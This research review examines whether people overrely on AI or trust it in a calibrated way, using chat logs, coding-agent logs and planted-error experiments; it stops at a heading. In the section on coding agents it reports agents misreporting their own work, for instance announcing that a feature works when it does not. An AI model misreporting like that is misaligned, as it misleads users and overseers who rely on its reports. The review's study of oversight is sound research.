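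Whether 28.7% is too low depends on how often the answers were wrong, which Biswas and Lin did not measure. Calibrated users would question wrong answers much more often than right ones, but users who did the opposite could produce the same overall figure. The answers also gave people little help in checking them. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A language model did the labelling, and a single human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it marked as questioning. The reviewer did not look for cases the model had missed.

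*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks with different stakes. Anthropic ran the Stanford team's questions over 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and gave the researchers only aggregate results. An AI classifier sorted tasks into four levels of stakes by how reversible they were, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. About a third of conversations had no task it could rate. Of the rest, 56% were consequential or high-stakes, meaning they involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

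People engaged more as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Calibrated trust should produce a pattern like this, which is probably the best evidence for it in the chat logs. But longer conversations don't necessarily reflect caution, since a contract takes more turns to draft than a birthday message.

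The pattern partly reverses at the highest stakes. People substantially reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, and they also criticised it less often. The share of conversations in which they mainly wanted to understand the output rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues describe these users as scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry about "the weakening of human oversight precisely where it matters most".

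Both interpretations are plausible. High-stakes conversations are most common in legal and financial guidance, where there is often no draft to rework. Someone about to sign a lease, for example, may be wise to ask what a clause means. But asking Claude to explain its own answer is a weak check, because the explanation can repeat the error. By these figures, the stakes were high and the person used the output unchanged in roughly 1% of all Claude.ai conversations, though some of those people will have read it carefully first.

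Shao and colleagues' classifier deserves some caution. They tested each of their measures on ten public conversations, found that the model agreed with them 56% of the time, and rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. This shows only that the instructions fit those conversations. Anthropic (2026), in a post about the access it gave to outside researchers, warned that results depend on how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats.

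People were most hands-off when they wanted Claude to make something. Claude worked largely by itself in 59% of conversations about creating slide decks and 53% of those about converting documents, compared with 5% of those about personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues suggest that errors in slide decks and converted documents are easy to catch. That explanation is reasonable for converted documents but less so for slide decks, where a wrong sales figure is hard to notice.

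### The AI Fluency Index

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what people question when Claude makes something for them. It starts from 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, defined with Anthropic as signs of safe and effective AI use. Only 11 can be observed in a conversation, because the other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in one's work, happen elsewhere. Claude models marked each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

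In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. People in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore recommends staying in the conversation, but the link is only a correlation, and any behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer conversation.

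In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, meaning an output such as code, a document or an interactive tool. People behaved differently in these:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
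| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

So people put more effort into their instructions but less into evaluating the results. The drop in questioning is more striking because they also iterated more, which usually comes with more questioning. Perhaps they spent many of the extra rounds adjusting the layout or features.

Anthropic gives three possible explanations and does not choose between them. People may see no need to question a polished result because it looks finished, which would be overreliance if its mistakes matter. They may use artifacts more for tasks like interface design, where appearance and function matter more than facts, so asking fewer questions about facts would make sense. Or they may be checking the result outside the conversation, for instance by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

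The second explanation can probably account for only part of the drop, because responses to tasks that don't seem to be about facts often contain factual claims. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 3,000 public ChatGPT conversations. Depending on the method, 18% to 51% of the conversations contained claims that needed checking, and methods that agreed fairly well with human judgement put the figure as high as 76%. Many of these claims came up in creative writing or editing, where the user hadn't asked for information. For example, a person who asks for a more persuasive cover letter may get one with an invented achievement.

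The index is least informative about the most directive conversations. Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who made one request and left with the result. Their chats can't show whether they checked the result, because they never sent a second message in which they could have questioned it.

### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

ChatGPT use moved in a different direction. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations by the company's economists and Harvard's David Deming. They classified messages as asking (seeking information or advice), doing (having ChatGPT perform a task) or expressing (mostly social or emotional conversation). According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, and doing made up 56% of messages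 at work. Asking grew faster than doing and reached 52% by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

ChatGPT users were moving towards questions at roughly the same time as Claude users were handing over more whole tasks. This doesn't mean ChatGPT users were more cautious. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and then takes both relies on the chatbot at least as much as someone who has it write an email, and someone who hands over a task can still put the result through ten rounds of revision.

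People also use the two products for different work. Technical help made up 5.1% of ChatGPT messages, according to Deming's newsletter, forklightning, while computing tasks made up about 37% of Claude.ai use in August 2025. Biswas and Lin (2026) applied the same three categories to public conversations, but only as a statistical control, so their paper doesn't extend the trend OpenAI reported.

### Checks that happen outside the chat

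People often check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had said. None of these requires another message to the chatbot, and the records that Biswas and Lin used don't include clicks on sources in the chat.

The checks that appear in logs are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone who looks up a tax threshold and finds that Claude was right has no reason to go back and say so, but someone who finds a mistake may return to complain. As a model improves, visible pushback should therefore decline even if people check as much as before.

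Shao and colleagues found some kind of friction in 49.7% of conversations, and hallucination was the source in 8.3% of those, or about 4% of all conversations. The true rate of hallucination could be much higher, because users don't complain about errors they don't notice, such as an invented citation they believe is real.

The amount of back-and-forth depends heavily on the product. In its June report, Anthropic compared blog posts and articles that people produced in chat or Cowork with those they produced in Claude Code. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A writer who switches from chat or Cowork to Claude Code will therefore look far more directive in the logs, even if they trust Claude no more than before and read the final draft just as carefully.

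## Coding-agent logs: approvals, interruptions and results

Coding-agent logs record more than chat logs, which end when the user copies the answer and leaves, because much of the work happens inside the tool. An agent such as Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands step by step, and by default it asks the user to approve each action. Its logs therefore show whether the user approved the steps one at a time or let the agent run, whether they stopped it partway, and often whether the code passed its tests.

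Some checking leaves no trace in the logs, such as reading the new code in a separate editor. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, found that oversight starts when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify the results. Approvals and interruptions cover only the middle of that process.

### Approvals and interruptions

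Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But people also interrupted more. Those with around ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn starts when the user sends a prompt and lasts until Claude stops.)

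Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each step beforehand seldom need to interrupt Claude, while experienced users let it run and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic took the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". If so, these users replaced a tedious check with a more efficient one, and the extra delegation is consistent with calibrated trust.

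On Claude.ai, by contrast, long-standing users delegated less than newcomers. The default setting may partly explain the difference. Everyone starts Claude Code with manual approval, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the rise may just come from people gradually setting up the tool the way they had always wanted it.

The most experienced users also used the tool unusually often. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that keen may have been quick to automate from the start.

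Developers who approve each action by hand don't always check it closely either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Switching to automatic approval may therefore lose less checking than it seems to. But the survey also counts against Anthropic's explanation, because developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by reviewing actions more closely.

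Developers who let a coding agent commit code (save changes to a project's history) without a manual approval can still read the commit afterwards. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely discussed data from the coding tool Cursor showing that the share of developers who allow this rose from 10% to around 40%. Gergely described that 40% as people who no longer personally check the code, which may be true of some of them.

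Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before stopping. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release, so Anthropic suggested that heavy users were also building up trust and trying more ambitious tasks.

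A smooth rise is consistent with both readings, because trust that grows a little with each good result would look the same whether the evidence justified it or the user was becoming complacent. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons, that the user base had doubled in about a month and that holiday hobby projects had ended, so here too a change in who was using the product may have affected the trend.

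The figures from Anthropic's staff are more informative because they include an outcome. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had intervened less out of carelessness, the success rate should have fallen, unless better models made up for it.

However, Claude judged the successes itself, as it did on Claude.ai, so they may include unnoticed errors. The two figures may not describe the same sessions, since the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories. Anthropic's staff also presumably know the model's weaknesses better than most customers do.

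### Why people interrupt

Anthropic's inference about active monitoring depends on why people interrupt. It had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common were these:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
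| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

Only the top row provides much evidence that people notice errors, and it includes people who had forgotten to tell Claude something. Someone who stops a slow agent is paying attention, but perhaps only to how long it is taking. The remaining 32% of interruptions were for other reasons.

The table pools new and experienced users. If the mix of reasons is the same for both, interruptions to add context or correct Claude rise from about 1.6 per 100 turns among new users to 2.9 among experienced ones. That would be a real but small increase in supervision. But the mix could differ, because experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them, or longer ones, which give them more time to get impatient or change their minds.

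Even a well-timed correction doesn't show how many errors the user missed. Suppose a user stops the agent to correct a mistake in three of every 100 turns. The user's catch rate is 75% if the agent goes wrong in four of those 100 turns, but 15% if it goes wrong in 20, even though the interruption rate is the same.

The timing of interruptions is more encouraging. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) examined the agent's last action before each user interruption in *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although this step makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions. Stopping a bad plan before the agent writes any code is an efficient way to supervise it. But this is also a natural point for users to change their minds, so some of these interruptions may not have corrected a mistake.

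Heavy users may not be able to watch their agents closely. Cursor found that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Complacency tends to set in when people handle several tasks at once. Someone with three agents running can still check each result at the end, but probably can't follow all three as they work.

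### Supervision as agents write more of the code

Researchers can use the SWE-chat dataset to examine whether people object less as they delegate more work to coding agents. Developers contribute by installing Entire, a tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they commit. By September 2026, the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects.

The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months. In Claude Code sessions, people interrupted about 4.5% of turns. They pushed back on what the agent had just done in about 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Both measures of supervision stayed fairly stable from January to September, even as the agent wrote more of the code. People also pushed back at about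 the same rate whether the agent wrote all of the code or only some of it.

The steady rate of pushback is evidence against the simplest version of the overreliance reading, in which people hand over more and stop objecting. If agents also made fewer mistakes over those months, people might have been catching a larger share of them. But the pushback category includes users who changed the requirements partway through, and the language model that labelled the prompts agreed with human judgement on what counted as pushback in only 79% of test cases. The rate per prompt can also stay level while each prompt produces more code, which would mean fewer objections per line.

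When the agent wrote practically everything, 65.0% of its code ended up in commits, compared with 55.9% of the agent's code when people wrote some themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean better-targeted output or less scrutiny.

They also ran an automated security scanner on the commits. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, about three times the 0.15 found when people and agents shared the writing. So people kept a larger share of the code in the sessions where it had more flaws, which looks more like a sign of weaker scrutiny than of better code. The two kinds of session may involve different projects, though, and a single scanner rule accounted for a third of all the findings. A flaw in a weekend project may also do too little harm to be worth looking for.

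SWE-chat's contributors are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. The tool saves a log only with a commit, so the dataset omits sessions in which users threw away all the agent's work, including cases where they did so after checking it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and a larger collection. They found that the number of breakdowns per user message, such as an agent misreading a request or ignoring an instruction, fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

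The decline in breakdowns could mean that agents improved, which would justify more delegation. But Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to something, so the number would also fall if developers noticed fewer problems. Part of the decline may also come from a change in the sample. Command-line sessions made up a growing share of it and had 5.1 breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 for sessions in code editors.

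In about 9% of the breakdowns, the log contained a fix. The agent made 91% of these fixes only after the developer pushed back, and made 3% of them on its own. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers who keep watching. The 3% probably understates how often agents fix their own mistakes, since a mistake fixed before the developer comments isn't counted.

In 22.6% of cases, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by announcing that a feature worked when it didn't. This kind of breakdown is especially relevant to overreliance because users who rely on the agent's closing message won't notice the error unless they try out the feature. Its share grew over time, even as faulty code made up less of the total.

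### Experts hand over more

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that beginners don't delegate the most, contrary to what we would expect if people delegated because they can't tell good work from bad. The paper covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

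Experts also got better results. Sessions rated novice reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same type and value of work, in the same month and on the same subject. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

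This favours the calibrated reading because an expert can specify a task precisely, which makes errors less likely, and can recognise a bad result quickly. An expert can therefore sensibly delegate a long piece of work that a novice should take in small steps.

The gap is much smaller, though, after controlling for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. With those controls, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions per prompt. That compounds to about 40% over four steps, compared with a raw difference of five actions versus 12. An expert's prompt may also set off more work because it contains more instructions. The longest chains, at about 16 actions, came when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Some of those prompts were presumably vague requests from people who had little idea how to proceed.

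The expertise rating is also a little circular. Claude based it partly on what the user asked it to verify and on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone who checks carefully is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, so the finding can't establish that knowledgeable people check more. A session that happens to go smoothly might also make its user look more competent.

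In the interruption rates from February, experienced users interrupted more often per turn than newcomers, but they may have interrupted less often per action. If experienced users' turns are longer than newcomers' by the same ratio as experts' turns are longer than novices', 100 newcomer turns contain about 500 actions and five interruptions, while 100 turns by experienced users contain about 1,200 actions and nine interruptions. Interruptions per action would then have fallen from 1% to 0.75%. This comparison is rough because experience with Claude Code isn't the same as knowledge of the task, but it shows that a higher rate per turn need not mean closer supervision.

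Evidence from other coding tools mostly supports the finding that experienced developers delegate more. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Developers accepted an agent's code about 6% more often, relative to the average, for each additional standard deviation of experience. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before generating code. However, junior developers accepted more code from Cursor's autocomplete feature.

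Schulz suggests that experienced developers may be better at directing agents, more confident in their ability to judge the code, or working on better-defined tasks. All three explanations are compatible with calibrated trust, although confidence in one's judgement can be misplaced.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) has more direct evidence of checking. The study covers 9,427 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) that agents helped write, with data up to 1 August 2025, about when directive use on Claude.ai peaked. Core developers, the fifth of developers who had done the most past work on their project, more often made sure the code had passed automated checks before accepting it. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge it without running any checks.

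The people who knew a project best checked more consistently, as calibrated trust would predict if they had more to lose from a mistake. However, some smaller projects may have no automated checks to run. Both groups accepted most of the code without changes (about 74% of pull requests). Only 22% of accepted pull requests had review comments, although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little reason to leave one.

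### What counts as success

In its June study, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if Claude judged that the person had achieved what they set out to do and the log contained at least one hard signal, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. This is a better measure than Claude's judgement alone, which was all that Anthropic had for Claude.ai.

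But two of the three signals can come from someone who relies on Claude too much. A user may commit code without reading it, or see a working screen and write "perfect" without noticing a wrong formula behind it. Passing tests are stronger evidence, though an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. The measure can also miss careful users who test the code elsewhere and never return to the session.

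A commit is also only an early step toward a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, had raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Anthropic could not observe whether people used the code from its sessions or later had to undo it.

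The same difficulty affects the study's apparently most encouraging result. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. As with the earlier fall in debugging on Claude.ai, one explanation is that the agent's code needed fewer repairs.

Much of this fall comes from growth in other kinds of work. Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. All other work shrank from about 76% of sessions to 59%. Even if fixing had kept the same share of these remaining sessions, it would have fallen to about 26% of all sessions. The growth in other uses of Claude Code therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the 14-point drop, which leaves about seven points to explain.

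Those seven points could be due to better code, agents repairing their own mistakes before a session ends, or users finding fewer of the bugs.

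## Experiments: do people catch AI errors, and do they adjust to accuracy?

Unlike logs, experiments can show how many errors people miss, because the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong and often planted the errors themselves. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the AI's accuracy or the pay for a right answer, and see whether people check more or less.

### How experiments score reliance

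People can accept AI advice when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Experiments count these two mistakes separately because someone who is too trusting and someone who is too suspicious may get the same number of answers right overall.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed one of the main ways of doing this in 2023. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer can't reveal whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The two measures therefore cover only disagreements. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their definitions:

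- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both, but even a sensible person sometimes follows advice that was very likely to be right and turns out wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also object that such definitions don't separate following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases.

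Guo and colleagues compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in every case. People overrely if they side with the AI in more of the disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. The researchers then divide the participant's shortfall from the ideal into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the participant does. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

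Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. Fifty of the questions are about wording, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are about figures, and the AI is right on only 15. The person follows the AI on 40 questions about wording and 20 about figures, chosen more or less at random within each kind.

| | Times the AI's answer is followed | Right answers |
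|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Participant | 60 | 64 |
| Ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI 60 times | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 80 |

The participant's relative AI reliance is 70% (42 of 60) and their relative self-reliance is 55% (22 of 40). The ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI on wording and never on figures, scores 75% and 87.5% on the same two measures. The participant gets 16 fewer answers right than the ideal. Four of those are reliance loss, because the participant follows the AI ten more times than the ideal does, and the other 12 are discrimination loss. Persuading the participant to trust the AI less would therefore recover only four of the 16 answers.

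Researchers use different labels for the same kind of reliance on AI. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as appropriate reliance in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. It is safer to compare studies by what people did than by the labels researchers used.

These scores leave out the time checking takes, so they can't show whether the AI's error rate was above or below the break-even rate when someone skipped a check. They also require the person to have an answer before seeing the AI's. People who hand over a whole task usually don't have one, so for these cases researchers plant errors in the AI's work and measure how often people catch them.

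### How many planted errors people catch

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents.

In the paper's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one to each question, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

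Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without critically evaluating it. In their experiment, people who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and about 32% when it was set to be wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so they averaged roughly 51%, slightly better than people who worked alone. Their confidence rose by more than their scores, from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale.

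Copying the chatbot every time would have given about 50% correct answers, which also beats working alone. Following it was therefore reasonable for people who couldn't solve the puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The lack of checking is harder to defend, because it takes only seconds. For example, if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

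Wrong advice also misleads professionals in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

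The drop in score allows a rough estimate of how often physicians reached the right diagnosis despite an AI error. If the errors didn't lower scores in the three error-free cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where physicians must have ranked the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time (or 54%, using the trial's adjusted difference). This isn't the rate at which they caught errors, because some may have spotted the error while others may never have opened the recommendation.

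An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

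The closest match to delegation is an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 people who knew Python used a coding agent to complete six programming tasks, such as writing a function that keeps a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the tests. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

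The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Some had run checks too general to expose the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits the evidence from Claude Code that people who know the subject get better results. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that people learn to check AI's work simply by using AI a lot.

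People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference was presumably time spent fixing it. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on those tasks, compared with 43% on the others, probably because they were reading or thinking. Logs that record only prompts and edits would not show this kind of checking.

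Reviewing a finished document can be harder still. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this with a paper that an AI system for scientific research had written about its own work, after the system's developers inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Four reviewers had an hour with the paper and the underlying code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error. Four other reviewers, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the system's research records, found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each.

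Eight reviewers are far too few for a precise estimate, and the developers were testing their own product. But the gap is large, which suggests that the share of errors people catch depends on their tools as well as on how careful they are. If reviewers find almost no errors in an hour of reading, it may be sensible to skip the reading, but it may still be unwise to rely on the paper.

People sometimes notice an AI error but do little about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings, yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). If the study had measured only final decisions, the experts would have appeared barely able to tell wrong ratings from correct ones.

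According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), most testers approved a dangerous request from a coding agent, and they did so more often late in a session.

Three of the experiments give a catch rate for individual errors:

| Experiment | What people checked | Share of AI outputs with a planted error | Errors caught or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Answers to puzzles | About half | 20% |
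| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its tests | A third, plus a third with visible defects | 39% |
| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | About a quarter | 44% |

All three catch rates are well below the 80% in the earlier example of an $8 check. At rates this low, many checks that seem worthwhile may not be, unless people can check more carefully or with better tools.

### Do people adjust?

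A low catch rate alone doesn't distinguish overreliance from calibrated trust, since people with calibrated trust also let some errors through. A better test is whether people check less when the AI improves, and more when mistakes matter more or checking gets easier. They mostly do, but it is harder to say whether they adjust enough, because few experiments establish what the best response would have been.

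In the classic experiment on accuracy, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI and randomly varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and were more likely to pick the candidate it recommended. They also assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that recruiters with the better AI didn't improve during the experiment, whereas those with the worse AI did.

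On its face, this means the recruiters cut their effort by more than was good for the employer. If they had worked as hard as the other group, the better recommendations should have made their assessments more accurate, not less.

Letting more errors through may have been worthwhile for the recruiters if it saved them enough effort, as in the earlier example. In Dell'Acqua's own model, people also put in less effort once the AI is good, because they have less to gain from it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a better AI can make the combined result worse, but weaker evidence that people misjudged the AI.

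#### Higher stakes

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

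The adjustment still seems too small. People in the paid group were right 64% of the time on a question without the chatbot and 63% of the time on questions with it. The chatbot, which was right half the time, didn't improve their accuracy on average, although they could have worked out their own answer first and used it to catch slips. In the control group, access to the chatbot raised the score from 42% to 50%. The paid group did save some effort by asking the chatbot, and they had at most six questions to learn how unreliable it was, too few to expect perfect adjustment.

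The second experiment suggests that people can also use AI too little. A 30-second limit on each question cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. The chatbot was as good as before, so people had more reason to use it. Yet they consulted it on 50% of questions, compared with 54% without a limit. This may be partly because typing a question and reading the reply uses up some of the 30 seconds.

#### Easier and harder checks

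Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose to overrely on AI. They have little reason to read an explanation of the AI's advice if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. Many researchers in the early 2020s had thought overreliance was more or less built into human thinking, because explanations kept failing to reduce it.

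In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and so did higher pay for a right answer. In the last study, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard.

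This is what the checking rule predicts, and it is good evidence that people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. It doesn't establish that they respond by the right amount, because Vasconcelos and colleagues compared conditions with each other and not with the best possible behaviour. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes research in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to check. If people now hand over longer and more complex work, it may be the work they are least inclined to check.

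Making checks easier doesn't always help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web on a person's behalf. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for everyday tasks, and 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers did not plant these errors. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

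Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

In Lijo's model of how long to check, people who can search faster should finish with fewer errors, because each minute of checking is more productive. These participants seem to have mostly saved time instead. That would be a mistake if the remaining errors were serious, but with 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

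#### Cues about accuracy

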